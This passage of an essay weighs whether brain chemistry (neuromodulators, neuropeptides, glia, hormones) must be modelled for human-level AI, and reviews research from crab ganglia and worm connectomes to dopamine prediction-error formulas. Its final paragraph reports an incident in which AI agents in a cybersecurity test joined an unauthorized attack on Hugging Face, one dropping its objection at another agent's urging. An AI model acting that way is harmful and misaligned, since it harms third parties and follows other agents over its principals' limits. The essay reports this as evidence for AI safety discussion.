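A machine has no tissue to keep alive, so it doesn't need the support that chemicals give to cells. But modes and messages affect what a brain computes, and a machine with no counterpart to them might be unable to do something people can do. These are therefore the jobs that matter for premise 2.

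### A crab's stomach

The best-understood example of mode-setting is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of 26 to 30 neurons that drives the foregut of crabs and lobsters. According to *Dopamine*, a review of dopamine's effects on movement, the ganglion produces a fast pyloric rhythm that filters food and a slower, intermittent gastric mill rhythm that chews it. *Women in Neuroscience*, a historical review, reports that when Eve Marder began studying the ganglion, most neuroscientists thought a circuit's wiring fixed its output. She found that the same circuit behaves differently under different neuromodulators.

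Experimenters can take the ganglion out of the animal and keep it working in a dish. They cut off the modulators that normally arrive from other ganglia, then add one chemical at a time to the surrounding fluid. The wiring stays the same throughout. *Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects of Short- and Long-Term Removal* (Hamood, Haddad and colleagues, 2015) found that cutting off the natural supply slowed the pyloric rhythm within 30 minutes and changed when the neurons fired relative to one another, and that these changes persisted.

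A single peptide can also change which rhythm a neuron fires with. *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron* describes a neuron called LPG, which normally fires only with the pyloric rhythm because it is electrically connected to that rhythm's pacemaker. When researchers added a neuropeptide, LPG began to alternate between short bursts in time with the pyloric rhythm and long bursts in time with the gastric mill rhythm. They also had to silence a second neuron, because the peptide alone excites it. In the living crab, the cell that releases the peptide inhibits that second neuron with glutamate.

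In the dish, the peptide is everywhere at once and its level doesn't follow the rhythm, so it cannot be the signal that times LPG's firing. The circuit generates the timing, and the peptide sets the circuit's mode by changing which timing it generates. The glutamate is closer to a message because it goes to one particular neuron. In the animal, the same cell releases both chemicals.

Switching modes can involve changing several properties of the circuit at once. Dopamine alters at least four kinds of electrical current in the pyloric neurons, the strength of their synapses, and the place on the axon where spikes begin. More than 30 substances modulate the ganglion, according to *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*. If each could only be present or absent, there would be about a billion combinations. Nobody has shown that more than a small number of these produce distinct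 behaviour, and some evidence suggests that many do not. *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* reports that moderate doses of modulators given together made the rhythms of different crabs more alike.

### The worm's second network

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons. In 1986, biologists published its connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which through synapses. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) adds a second map, showing which neurons could affect one another through neuropeptides.

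The team started from a laboratory screen of more than 55,000 possible pairings between a peptide and a receptor. In 461 of them, the peptide activated the receptor. The team kept only the pairings that worked at low concentrations, which left 92 pairs of genes, and looked up which of these genes are active in each neuron. They counted one neuron as linked to another if the first made a peptide, the second made a matching receptor, and the two had fibres in the same bundle.

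By this rule, 34% of all possible peptide links exist, compared with 2.5% of possible synaptic links. Only about 5% of the neuron pairs that peptides link also have a synapse between them. The synaptic network has a tightly connected core of 11 neurons, while the peptide network's core has 156, more than half of all the neurons.

These numbers offer only limited support for premise 1, because they show which neurons could affect each other but not how often they do or what job the peptide does. For example, the worm dies without its two CAN neurons, which have no chemical synapses but many peptide links, so some of those links may serve to keep the animal alive. The peptide FLP-20 does two jobs, depending on how neurons release it. A quick release after a touch briefly rouses the worm, while slow, continual release produces lasting changes in circuits for smell.

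Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016), in *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, found that dopamine, serotonin and related chemicals form a different, star-shaped network in the worm. A few hub neurons send signals to many others, which is a sensible arrangement for setting modes. A simple mathematical model in *Ising dynamics on multilayer networks with heterogeneous layers* (2025) also suggests that chemical signals outside synapses mostly adjust activity that starts elsewhere. Each neuron in the model has on average about 79 links outside synapses and only 8 through them, yet the denser network typically does not generate large-scale activity on its own.

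Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured the signals directly. They engineered worms whose neurons become active under a particular light and glow more brightly when active, and kept the worms still but awake. Every 30 seconds, they activated one neuron for up to half a second and recorded the others in the head. Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded to the first consistently enough to pass a strict statistical test.

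They then ran the same experiment in a simulation built from the connectome. Its predictions were worse than guessing the average response every time, with R², the usual measure of fit, below zero (1 is perfect agreement). Adjusting the strength of each synapse, and whether it excites or inhibits, improved the fit, but it was still poor.

To see whether chemicals travelling outside the synapses explained part of the gap, the team tested 18 mutant worms with a defect in releasing neuropeptides, dopamine and similar messengers. The connectome predicted the mutants' responses somewhat better than those of normal worms. In 53 pairs of neurons, the second neuron responded in normal worms but not in mutants. These responses were about as fast as the rest, and most of the pairs had a matching peptide and receptor. Randi and colleagues conclude that the peptides in such cases act much like ordinary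 neurotransmitters, which would mean that they carry messages between neurons.

This is the best evidence here that a neuropeptide carries specific information, but the mutants lack these chemicals all the time. Peptides might instead keep a circuit in a mode that lets signals pass along its wires, in which case removing them would silence the same pairs. The matching receptors make a direct message more likely but don't prove it. The 53 pairs are only 4% of the 1,310, although the true share is probably higher because the test was strict and missed pairs that use both routes.

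About a year later, *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, from the same laboratory, gave reason to put less weight on the poor fit. It fitted a simple model to the recordings and allowed links only where the connectome has synapses. Worms differ, so even real recordings from some worms predict those from others imperfectly. In worms left out of the fitting, the model predicted responses 92% as well as that limit allows. Scrambling the connectome made the predictions much worse, and adding links beyond the connectome did not improve them. Signals passing through several neurons in turn could explain many of the responses between unconnected neurons.

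Andrew Leifer, who runs the laboratory, said in The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* that most signalling happens along the wires. Matthew Creamer, who worked on the model, added that chemical signals outside the synapses may still be very important for a given connection, and that differences between worms could hide some of the signals' effect.

The model's success doesn't show that the worm could do without peptides. Its connection strengths come from recordings of worms whose peptides were active, so they may already include the peptides' average effects. The worms were also all immobilised, and a model of animals in one condition cannot show what happens when a worm becomes hungry or falls asleep. *Connectomes*, a review, similarly notes that simulations built on wiring diagrams assume a single state of the nervous system.

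Size is another problem in going from worms to people. A peptide can drift across much of a worm's head fairly quickly, but Randi and colleagues note that larger brains might limit how fast, how strongly and how far peptides act.

### Waking up a simulated cortex

Ann Kennedy, a theoretical neuroscientist at Scripps Research, describes neuromodulators and neuropeptides as "almost like a context signal" that makes a network behave differently in different conditions (Middlebrooks, 2025, *Ann Kennedy explains the theoretical neuroscience of survival behaviors*). One example in mammals is the change between waking and sleeping. In *Quantitative anatomy and biophysical modeling of ascending neuromodulatory systems*, a study from Newcastle University, the Swiss Blue Brain Project and Spanish laboratories, Colangelo, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) examined how three neuromodulators might produce that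 change.

Researchers stained the brains of two-week-old rats to count the places where fibres release acetylcholine, dopamine and serotonin in a patch of cortex that handles touch. They then added these release points to a detailed simulation of 163,528 neurons. By their rough estimate, 281 acetylcholine fibres, 102 dopamine fibres and 53 serotonin fibres supply all the simulated neurons. So few fibres can hardly send a separate signal to each neuron, but they could easily change the state of the whole patch.

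The simulation began in a sleep-like state with about two slow waves per second. The researchers activated one set of fibres 20 times per second for two seconds and ran each simulation 30 times. When the fibres acted through synapses, the power of the slow waves fell by 68% with acetylcholine, about 49% with dopamine and 87% with serotonin. Serotonin also produced a faster rhythm of five to eight waves per second. The paper's discussion gives 30% for dopamine and doesn't explain the difference.

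All three chemicals set a mode in these simulations, which included very little chemistry. Each chemical pushed certain types of cell towards or away from firing for a fraction of a second at a time. The team left out the reactions inside cells because nobody has the measurements needed to include them. For acetylcholine, this was enough to reproduce an effect seen in living animals. The dopamine and serotonin results are predictions, because the team had to take many of the values from other parts of the cortex and knew of no network measurements in this region to check the results against. None of the simulations tested whether the cortex could recognise or learn anything.

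A second finding could give acetylcholine a more specific role. When the simulated chemical spread through the surrounding fluid, the slow waves fell by up to 99%, more than in animal experiments. Simulations in which it was released at synapses, or spread only a little, matched the experiments better. Release at synapses could let neurons affect particular cells, as a message would require. Newcastle University's press release, *How the brain's chemical messengers control consciousness and sleep* (2026), says this resolves a long-standing debate, but the paper says that conclusive evidence will need large three-dimensional electron-microscope reconstructions.

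### Glia that keep count of failure

The strongest evidence that astrocytes take part in computation comes from young zebrafish. In *Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior*, Mu and colleagues (2019) held the fish in place in a virtual environment and stopped the scenery from moving when they tried to swim. The fish struggled for a while and then gave up. During the failed attempts, neurons that release noradrenaline became active, and calcium built up in nearby astrocytes. Disabling those astrocytes made the fish give up less, and activating them made the fish stop swimming.

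Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, traced the next steps. Noradrenaline makes the astrocytes release ATP, a molecule better known for supplying cells with energy. Outside the cell, ATP turns into adenosine, which suppresses swimming by acting on neurons in the hindbrain.

The astrocytes therefore add up the fish's recent failures over time and then switch it from struggling to being passive, which is much more than routine maintenance. This involves little information, however, since a running total of failures is roughly one number.

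### Thyroid hormone and the growing brain

Thyroid hormone, which the body makes using iodine, has the clearest effect on human intelligence of any hormone. A severe shortage before birth can cause lifelong intellectual disability, often together with deafness and trouble walking. Pharoah, Buttfield and Hetzel (1971) tested whether iodine could prevent this in a highland valley of Papua New Guinea where the condition was common (*Neurological damage to the fetus resulting from severe iodine deficiency during pregnancy*). They injected alternate families with iodised oil and the others with salt water. Of the children born afterwards, 26 of the 534 with untreated mothers had the condition, compared with 7 of the 498 with treated mothers. Six of those 7 mothers had already been pregnant when injected.

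The timing matters because thyroid hormone helps young neurons mature and form connections. Doctors in many countries now test newborns' thyroid function, and babies whose thyroid doesn't work usually develop normal intelligence if they start taking the hormone within the first weeks of life. Treatment that starts much later cannot undo the damage.

The hormone counts as support under the replacement test, because a child can take a measured daily dose, unrelated to what the child sees or learns that day, and still learn to read and do sums. A human being needs the hormone to become intelligent, but a machine's builders can learn from this only that a brain needs the right conditions to grow. They have to get a working network some other way, such as training. Adults whose thyroid fails often become slow and forgetful until they get treatment, so the hormone may also affect the brain's general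 pace, which is closer to a mode than to support.

### The card game

The card game that Thagard used to link emotion with good decisions is the Iowa gambling task. If one explanation of its results is right, signals from the body have a very specific job in human thought.

In *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy*, Bechara and colleagues (1997) asked 10 healthy people and 6 patients to pick 100 cards from four decks. The patients had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region above the eyes. Two decks paid $100 a card in play money but had such large penalties that players lost a net $250 for every ten cards. The other two paid only $50 a card, but players gained a net $250 for every ten cards. The researchers stopped the game at intervals to ask players what they thought was going on, and measured tiny changes in their sweating.

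Healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck. They also started to favour the good decks before they could explain why. The patients showed no such warning response and went on choosing badly, including three who had worked out which decks were bad. Bechara and colleagues proposed that unconscious signals, which record how earlier choices felt, guide people before conscious knowledge does. In one version of this idea, the signals come from the body itself and carry something like a message to the brain about a particular option.

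Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the original questions were too vague to reveal what players knew. They asked players to rate each deck, estimate what it would pay and say which one they would choose. Players who chose well could nearly always report enough knowledge to explain their choices, and they often knew which decks were better before they consistently chose them. If so, the results don't require an unconscious signal, because players might sweat when they already know that a deck is risky.

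The patients' poor play has a plausible explanation that does not involve the body. The bad decks look good at first, because the large penalties come later, so players have to abandon an early preference. In *Different underlying impairments in decision-making following ventromedial and dorsolateral frontal lobe damage in humans*, Fellows and Farah (2005) rearranged the cards so that the penalties showed up early. Patients with the same kind of damage then played normally, so the original patients may have had trouble changing their minds.

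Feelings may still be useful in decisions. But the experiment did not change the level of any hormone or neuromodulator, so it cannot show that decisions depend on one, much less that a chemical carries the information about which deck to avoid.

### Which abilities depend on the chemistry

Premise 1 is very well supported for being awake, switching between behaviours, knowing when to give up, and growing a normal brain. It also holds for some abilities closer to what people mean by intelligence. Drachman and Leavitt (1974, *Human Memory and the Cholinergic System*) gave healthy young volunteers scopolamine, which blocks one family of acetylcholine receptors. The volunteers could still repeat a short string of digits but were much worse at storing longer lists. Learning from reward also depends on dopamine.

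The evidence is thinner for reasoning, mathematics and language. Tiredness and drugs can disrupt all of them, as one would expect if chemistry sets the mode in which the brain reasons. The patients Thagard described could still calculate, so at least some of the machinery for feeling and deciding is separate from the machinery for calculating. Kennedy described the reverse case in mice, which suggests a similar separation. Mice that grew up with no cortex or hippocampus could still groom, mate, fight and escape from threats, although they did not learn especially well.

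The biological-detail argument would be strongest if chemicals outside ordinary synapses carried the detailed content of human thought, such as the next step in a proof. The nearest thing to evidence for this comes from 53 pairs of neurons in a worm. The lack of evidence in people counts less against this idea than it otherwise would, because nobody can activate neurons one at a time in a living human brain and then repeat the experiment with neuropeptide release disabled.

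## Whether a simpler description can do the same work

Some brain chemicals set modes or carry messages, and a machine may have to do those jobs in some other way, so a modest version of premise 2 looks right. Premise 3 is the much stronger claim that nothing simpler than a detailed model of the chemistry could do them. Researchers have already replaced several pieces of brain chemistry with short descriptions, and what those descriptions lose is the best evidence for or against premise 3.

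### A formula for dopamine

Dopamine is the best case for describing brain chemistry more abstractly. Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys receiving drops of juice. At first the neurons fired a burst when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal such as a light preceded the juice, the neurons fired the burst at the signal instead, and the juice caused no extra firing. If no juice followed the signal, the neurons fired less than usual at about the moment the juice was due.

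In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that this pattern matches a quantity from machine learning. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had developed it in the 1980s for programs that learn by trial and reward:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the future reward the learner expects from its current situation s. The learner then receives a reward r, which may be zero, and enters a new situation s′. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward prediction error δ is positive when things go better than expected and negative when they go worse. The learner corrects its expectation by replacing V(s) with V(s) + αδ, where α is the learning rate.

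Suppose the juice is worth 1, γ is 0.9, α is 0.2, and nothing of value follows the juice. On the first trial the light means nothing to the monkey, so V(light) is 0. When the juice arrives, δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and V(light) rises to 0.2. On the second trial δ = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and V(light) rises to 0.36. After many trials V(light) is close to 1, so the juice gives a δ of about zero. The light comes on without warning, when the monkey expects roughly nothing, so it gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. If the juice then fails to come, δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. These values correspond to the burst at the light, the lack of response to the juice and the dip when the juice is missing.

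Later experiments tested whether dopamine drives the learning, since the match could have been a coincidence. Once rats have learned that a tone predicts sugar, they normally learn very little about a flashing light that is later added to the tone, because the sugar is no surprise and δ is near zero. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A causal link between prediction errors, dopamine neurons and learning*, artificially activated the rats' dopamine neurons just as the expected sugar arrived. The rats then learned about the light as well.

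The formula contains no receptors, enzymes or molecules, and it works in machines. In the early 1990s, several years before the 1997 paper, Gerald Tesauro at IBM used the same kind of error signal to train a backgammon program that played almost as well as the best humans.

The formula leaves out some of what dopamine does. People with Parkinson's disease lose dopamine neurons and have trouble starting movements, but the formula has no term for movement. *Rapid signalling in distinct dopaminergic axons during locomotion and reward* (Howe and Dombeck, 2016) found that some dopamine fibres in mice signal when the animal speeds up, while others respond to reward. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine in another part of the mouse brain signals how unexpected an action is, whether or not it leads to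 a reward. This could help explain how habits form.

A single δ is also too simple for reward. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020), Dabney and colleagues found that some dopamine neurons in mice respond to a middling reward as if it were worse than expected, while others respond as if it were better. Together they can represent the whole range of likely rewards, whereas a single δ tracks only the average. The team looked for this pattern in mice because AI researchers had already built programs that learn this way.

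Jeong and colleagues (2022) challenged prediction error more fundamentally in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. They argue that animals look back from a reward to whatever came before it, instead of predicting forward from each cue, and that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. In several of their mouse experiments, this account predicted dopamine release better than δ did. Supporters of prediction error have replied with more elaborate versions of the formula, and the dispute is still open.

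The 1997 formula is therefore incomplete and may be wrong about something important. But the rival accounts are also short algorithms that run on ordinary computers. Researchers have needed different formulas for different parts of the brain, and so far none of these formulas has had to include the chemistry inside cells. That is good evidence against premise 3 for learning from reward, though the premise could still hold for other things dopamine does.

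### Four chemicals as four settings

In *Metalearning and Neuromodulation* (2002), Kenji Doya proposed extending this approach to other neuromodulators. Any program that learns from reward has a few settings that control how it learns, and programmers often have to tune them by hand. Doya suggested that the brain uses neuromodulators to tune its own versions of these settings.

| Chemical | Proposed role |
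|---|---|
| Dopamine | carries the error δ itself |
| Serotonin | sets γ, how much distant rewards count |
| Noradrenaline | sets β, how reliably the learner picks the option that looks best |
| Acetylcholine | sets α, how fast new experience replaces old |

Small changes in these settings can change behaviour a great deal. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for 35% of its full value, while at 0.99 it counts for 90%. A common rule using β makes the chance of choosing an option proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the reward the learner expects from it. If two options have Q values of 1 and 0, the learner picks the better one 73% of the time when β is 1 and 99% when β is 5.

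If Doya is right, an error signal and three adjustable numbers can describe much of what these chemicals do for learning, and AI systems can already have all four. However, the evidence suggests that this description is too simple. In *Optogenetic Activation of Dorsal Raphe Serotonin Neurons Enhances Patience for Future Rewards* (2014), Miyazaki and colleagues, including Doya, found that activating serotonin neurons makes mice wait longer for food, as the theory predicts. But in *An effect of serotonergic stimulation on learning rates for rewards apparent after long intertrial intervals* (2018), Iigaya and colleagues found that it can also make mice learn faster, an effect Doya attributed to acetylcholine. Mammals have at least 14 types of serotonin receptor, so a single number probably doesn't describe everything they do.

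A simpler description could still work even if Doya's exact mapping is wrong. If the true list had forty settings that varied by brain region, engineers would have to search longer, but they could still store the settings as forty numbers per region. Premise 3 holds only if the chemistry's effects depend on so much molecular detail that no manageable list could capture them.

### Imitating one neuron

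Counting how many simple units it takes to imitate one realistic neuron is a direct way to measure what such a unit leaves out. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London did this in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021). They started with a computer model of a large neuron in the rat's cortex. The model divides the cell's branches into many small compartments and tracks the electrical currents in each. They sent random patterns of signals to the model's synapses and recorded its spikes. Then they trained artificial networks to predict those spikes to the millisecond from the same signals.

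Such networks are built in layers, with each layer's outputs feeding the next. Shallow networks imitated the neuron badly, and imitating it well took between five and eight layers. One successful network used seven layers of 128 units, or 896 units, to imitate a single neuron.

The researchers then removed the model neuron's NMDA receptors, the coincidence-detecting glutamate receptors that Thagard described. Without them, a network with just one layer between its inputs and its output was enough, so most of the extra depth was due to a single kind of molecule.

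Both sides can cite this experiment. For those who think detail matters, it shows that the standard artificial unit is a poor stand-in for a cortical neuron, and that the NMDA receptor is the reason. It also suggests that an artificial network equivalent to a brain would be much larger than a count of neurons implies. But the successful network was made of ordinary artificial units, with more arithmetic in place of receptors. NMDA receptors clearly matter to what the neuron does, which fits premise 1, but the network reproduced the neuron's spikes without modeling them, which counts against premise 3.

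The number 896 also depends on the choice of unit. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), Spieler and colleagues designed a more elaborate unit with several internal memories, each fading at its own speed. It matched the same neuron's behaviour with fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, while the earlier deep network had millions. As with air pressure in the kettle calculation, adding a well-chosen quantity made up for much of the missing detail.

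The experiment is seriously limited because Beniaguev and colleagues imitated a model rather than a living cell. The model had no neuromodulators, no genes switching on and off, and no lasting changes in its synapses. The experiment therefore tested whether arithmetic can replace fast chemistry at the synapse, but not whether it can replace the slower chemistry that Thagard emphasises.

### Birds and planes

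Nobody has a good short description of most of what goes on in a brain. The brain's intricacy may seem to make it unlikely that anyone will find one soon, but Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), argues that it is almost no evidence either way. (Daniel Kokotajlo now makes forecasts with the AI Futures Project, so he has since put his name to short timelines.)

Kokotajlo argues that evolution produces intricate, efficient designs even where a crude design would do the job. Even if a simple network ten times the size of a human brain, trained for ten times as long, were enough for very powerful AI, human brains would still look as they do. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and make birth even more dangerous, so evolution favored ways of getting more from a small brain. A much longer childhood would give predators more time to eat the child, so evolution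 favored built-in instincts over leaving everything to learning. Selection also acts on millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway, so elaborate improvements require almost nothing extra. Kokotajlo adds that much of the brain's complexity may have little to do with ability and may instead keep the animal interested in survival and reproduction.

If he is right, the brain's complexity is very weak evidence that a simple design would not be enough for human-level AI. Suppose a person gives even odds that a simple design would be enough. Suppose also that brains would be certain to look complicated if a simple design were not enough, and 99% likely to look complicated if it were. Seeing that brains are complicated should lower the person's estimate from 50% to 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 1), or about 49.7%.

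Kokotajlo uses flight as an example of a simpler description being enough. A sceptic in the 1890s could have listed many features of birds that flying machines lacked and that nobody fully understood, such as flapping, feathers and the ability to soar for hours without effort. Kokotajlo guessed that the key factor was an engine's power relative to its weight, and then had an assistant collect figures on historical engines. Powered flight arrived at about the time engines caught up with bird muscle on this measure. He concludes that the Wright brothers' insights determined who flew first, but not the decade in which it happened.

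He calls this weak evidence about AI and would like a wider study of inventions that have a natural counterpart. That caution is sensible, because other examples point the other way. The sun runs on nuclear fusion, and engineers have known since the 1950s roughly what temperature, density and confinement a fusion power plant needs, but there is still no commercial one.

The analogy holds in some important ways. Birth doesn't limit the size of an AI as it limits the size of a human brain, and AI builders can use far more energy than an animal can. They also judge the machine by what it does, as people judge a plane by whether it flies. But flight is one ability, and human-level AI has to cover the full range of human cognitive work. If the goal in 1900 had been a machine that did *everything* a bird does, the sceptic's list would have been quite a good guide to what was missing. Engineers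 would still be working towards that goal, because planes can't land on a twig, feed themselves or grow new wings. Kokotajlo was forecasting transformative AI, which could change the world while remaining worse than people at some things, so the analogy suits his target better than it suits human-level AI.

Power was also less decisive than his argument suggests. He imagines a simple craft with rotors at its tips and a low centre of gravity to keep it steady, to show how a strong enough engine makes design easy. But a low centre of gravity does not stabilise a hovering craft, so even with powerful engines, somebody would still have had to work out how to control it. Flight also evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence has evolved only once, which may mean that flight is easier to achieve.

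Kokotajlo does not dismiss every argument from biology, but he thinks a good one has to show both that powerful AI probably needs whatever AI lacks and that engineers won't work it out fairly soon after networks reach the right size and amount of training. One candidate is the ability to learn from few examples. Nobody can practise running a company a million times, so an AI that needed a million tries might never learn to do it, and larger networks might not fix this quickly enough. Kokotajlo sketches this argument without accepting it, and he doesn't mention chemistry in it.

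Most of the chemical examples fail at least one of his tests. Thyroid hormone is essential to a growing brain, but a machine has no use for it. A capable machine would probably need to give up after repeated failure, as zebrafish do, but a running total of failures is easy to program. To pass both tests, a chemical would have to do something that machines need and that nobody knows how to describe simply.

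*Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts* makes a broader argument from history. It is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns against superhuman AI. Many scientists once believed that living things worked by principles beyond ordinary chemistry. In 1828 Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a component of urine, without using any living thing. Lord Kelvin still thought that the growth of a plant from a seed was infinitely beyond the reach of existing science, and he was wrong. The supplement concludes that things seem mysterious because people don't understand them, and that the mystery is no barrier to building a machine that thinks.

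This is a good reply to anyone who says that human-level AI is impossible, but it gives little help in predicting how long it will take. Biologists did not learn the structure of DNA until 1953, 125 years after Wöhler made urea. Someone who predicted in 1828 that chemistry would eventually explain heredity, but only after more than a century, would have been right.

### Whether the brain has a correct description

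The replies so far assume that engineers can tell which parts of the chemistry matter. Rosa Cao, a philosopher at Stanford, doubts that neuroscience offers any general way to do this. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Rosa Cao, August 7, 2019*, she does not believe that the brain's computations have one privileged description. Many different models could reproduce different parts of its behaviour, each within some margin of error. A researcher has to say which behaviour a model must reproduce, and how accurately, before deciding what it should include.

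Cao also thinks the brain is much harder to simplify than a computer. Her reason, which resembles Milinkovic and Aru's point about levels, is that the brain doesn't separate its functions from its chemistry and uses the chemistry to compute efficiently. When two proteins interact in a cell, the brain gets the result directly, but a simulation needs a lot of computation to work it out.

Cao's example is *E. coli*, a bacterium with no neurons. In 2019, she said that researchers had put a lot of effort and computing power into modelling its behaviour and had not yet succeeded. They have made impressive progress since then. *Simultaneous cross-evaluation of heterogeneous E. coli datasets via mechanistic simulation* (Macklin et al., 2020) presents a model of a single cell, but the model includes only 43% of the bacterium's well-understood genes.

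Yet some of the same bacterium's behaviour can be described more simply. *E. coli* swims towards food by comparing the amount of food around it now with the amount a moment ago, and it adjusts so that it responds to changes whether food is scarce or plentiful. *Robustness in simple biochemical networks* (Barkai and Leibler, 1997) explained this adjustment with a small set of equations, without modelling the whole cell. The model also predicted that the adjustment would stay precise even if the amounts of the proteins involved changed severalfold, and later experiments confirmed this.

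That fits Cao's own position. She grants that a model containing only the processes that matter for a set of cognitive tasks might not need much computing power, but adds that it is hard to have intuitions about such a model when nobody has a method for finding those processes. Without such a method, supporters of premise 3 cannot assume that the molecular description is the real one and that everything else is a poor copy, nor can people who expect human-level AI soon assume that today's networks already contain everything important.

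The right level of description depends on the purpose, as an example from the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls shows. *A Neuroscience Levels of Explanation Approach to the Mind and the Brain* (Rolls, 2021) describes how part of a rat's hippocampus could recall a whole memory from a fragment, such as remembering who was in a room from seeing the room again. At the lowest level, neurons release glutamate, which opens channels in other cells. One level up, neurons that were active together during the original event have strong connections, so activating a few of them activates the rest. Across the whole population of about 300,000 neurons, the activity settles into the stored pattern that best fits the fragment. Rolls estimates that such a network can hold about 10,000 memories. Someone building a memory like this can start from the population-level description without modelling glutamate.

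Rolls adds that describing the steps is the useful way to understand how people do arithmetic, while describing how neurons work may be more useful for treating a psychiatric disorder. A doctor prescribing a drug has to consider receptors because the drug acts on them. Much of the evidence that chemistry matters comes from drugs, injuries and disease, where the chemical level is the right one to study. This evidence does not show that an engineer has to work at that level too.

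Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, goes further than Cao in *The Brain Abstracted* (2024). She argues that neuroscientists simplify because brains are too complicated to study in any other way, and then tend to mistake the simplicity of their models for a fact about the brain. The mistake is easier to make because researchers control experimental conditions until the animal behaves simply enough to fit a simple model. In one of her examples, many scientists in the early twentieth century thought that complicated behaviour was built out of reflexes, and laboratory work seemed to support them. She thinks researchers could make a similar mistake by taking the helpful comparison between the brain and a computer too literally.

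The history of dopamine research supports some of this. The formula for δ fit the data very well when monkeys sat still and received juice after a signal. Researchers found more exceptions when they studied animals that were running around and when they looked at more parts of the brain.

Chirimuuta's argument is a strong objection to one case for short timelines, namely that artificial networks have captured the essence of the brain and only need to get bigger. It matters less if we judge a machine by its results, because a machine can work well even if it is a bad description of a brain. For example, McCulloch and Pitts were trying to explain the nervous system in 1943 when they accidentally laid the foundation for artificial intelligence, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025). Their on-off units were far too simple as a description of neurons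 but were still extremely useful to engineers.

### Digestion, computation and chemical signals

Philosophers also disagree about whether the brain's computations depend on what the brain is made of. *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters*, the abstract of a talk for a 2026 philosophy conference, sets out the usual view by comparing computation with digestion. Digestion changes particular substances in particular ways, so nothing can digest bread without those chemical reactions. Computation, however, is defined by rules for handling signals, and anything with enough distinguishable states can follow the rules, whether it is made of silicon, cogs or neurons. This property is called medium independence.

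Spikes seem to fit the usual view that computation doesn't depend on its medium, since what matters is their rate and timing, which a silicon circuit can reproduce. But the abstract points out that nobody has shown that neurotransmitters *cannot* also be part of what the brain computes with, and the talk aims to provide evidence that some of them are. If so, at least one familiar belief is wrong. Perhaps some thinking isn't computation, brains don't compute in the sense that existing mathematics describes, or some computation does depend on its medium. The Transmitter's *Brains aren’t computational machines, so what are they?* (2026) presents a December 2026 debate in which two neuroscientists and a philosopher still disagree about whether to call what brains do "computation".

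Even if neurotransmitters are part of the brain's computation, that does not by itself show that the computation can only be done with them. In 1994 Leonard Adleman used strands of DNA in a test tube to find a route that visits each of seven points exactly once. The DNA carried the computation, but a laptop can solve the same puzzle without DNA.

Even if some human thinking does depend on its medium as digestion does, it's unclear why this should delay human-level AI. Digestion produces substances, and a computer simulation of a stomach produces none of them. Cognitive work produces a proof, a diagnosis, a plan or a decision, and a proof is equally valid whatever produced it. The comparison with digestion would support premise 2 only if some kind of cognitive work produced a chemical result, and it's hard to think of one that does.

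In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), Cao argues that what a part does limits what it can be made of. If neurons respond to many chemicals and change with use, an artificial neuron that could take a real one's place in a living brain would have to do the same, and few materials might allow it. This could make it very difficult to replace a brain one cell at a time, but the parts of an AI system built from scratch don't have to work with living cells.

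### Borrowing the design without the material

On a middle view, biology supplies design principles that AI still lacks but no material that AI must use. Science and Culture's *Is Anyone Home in the Machine?* (2026) reports a version of this view from the psychologists Gaurav Suri and Jay McClelland. They think human minds and language models rest on the same principles: simple units, connections that change with learning, and knowledge spread across many units. But they also say today's AI systems generally lack goals of their own, because the goals that organise their behaviour come largely from their designers. People have brain systems that can maintain a goal for a decade or more, and Suri thinks engineers could eventually build such systems into AI.

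Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* proposes how the brain does this. Much of the brain, including the cortex, begins rather like an untrained network that could learn almost anything. A smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, follows fairly fixed rules that evolved, and these rules steer what the rest learns. Many of the hormones in Thagard's argument act on this steering part. On this account, they supply the standard of success that he thought computers lacked.

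In *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026), Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argues that in biological brains a small set of wants keeps lasting control over a much larger system for thinking. He draws a lesson for AI safety by contrasting this with a July 2026 incident in which roughly 700 of about 1,200 AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", but dropped the objection when another agent urged it on. Zador says the agents knew the action was wrong but did not care, by which he means only that the fact was represented inside them and did not change what they did.

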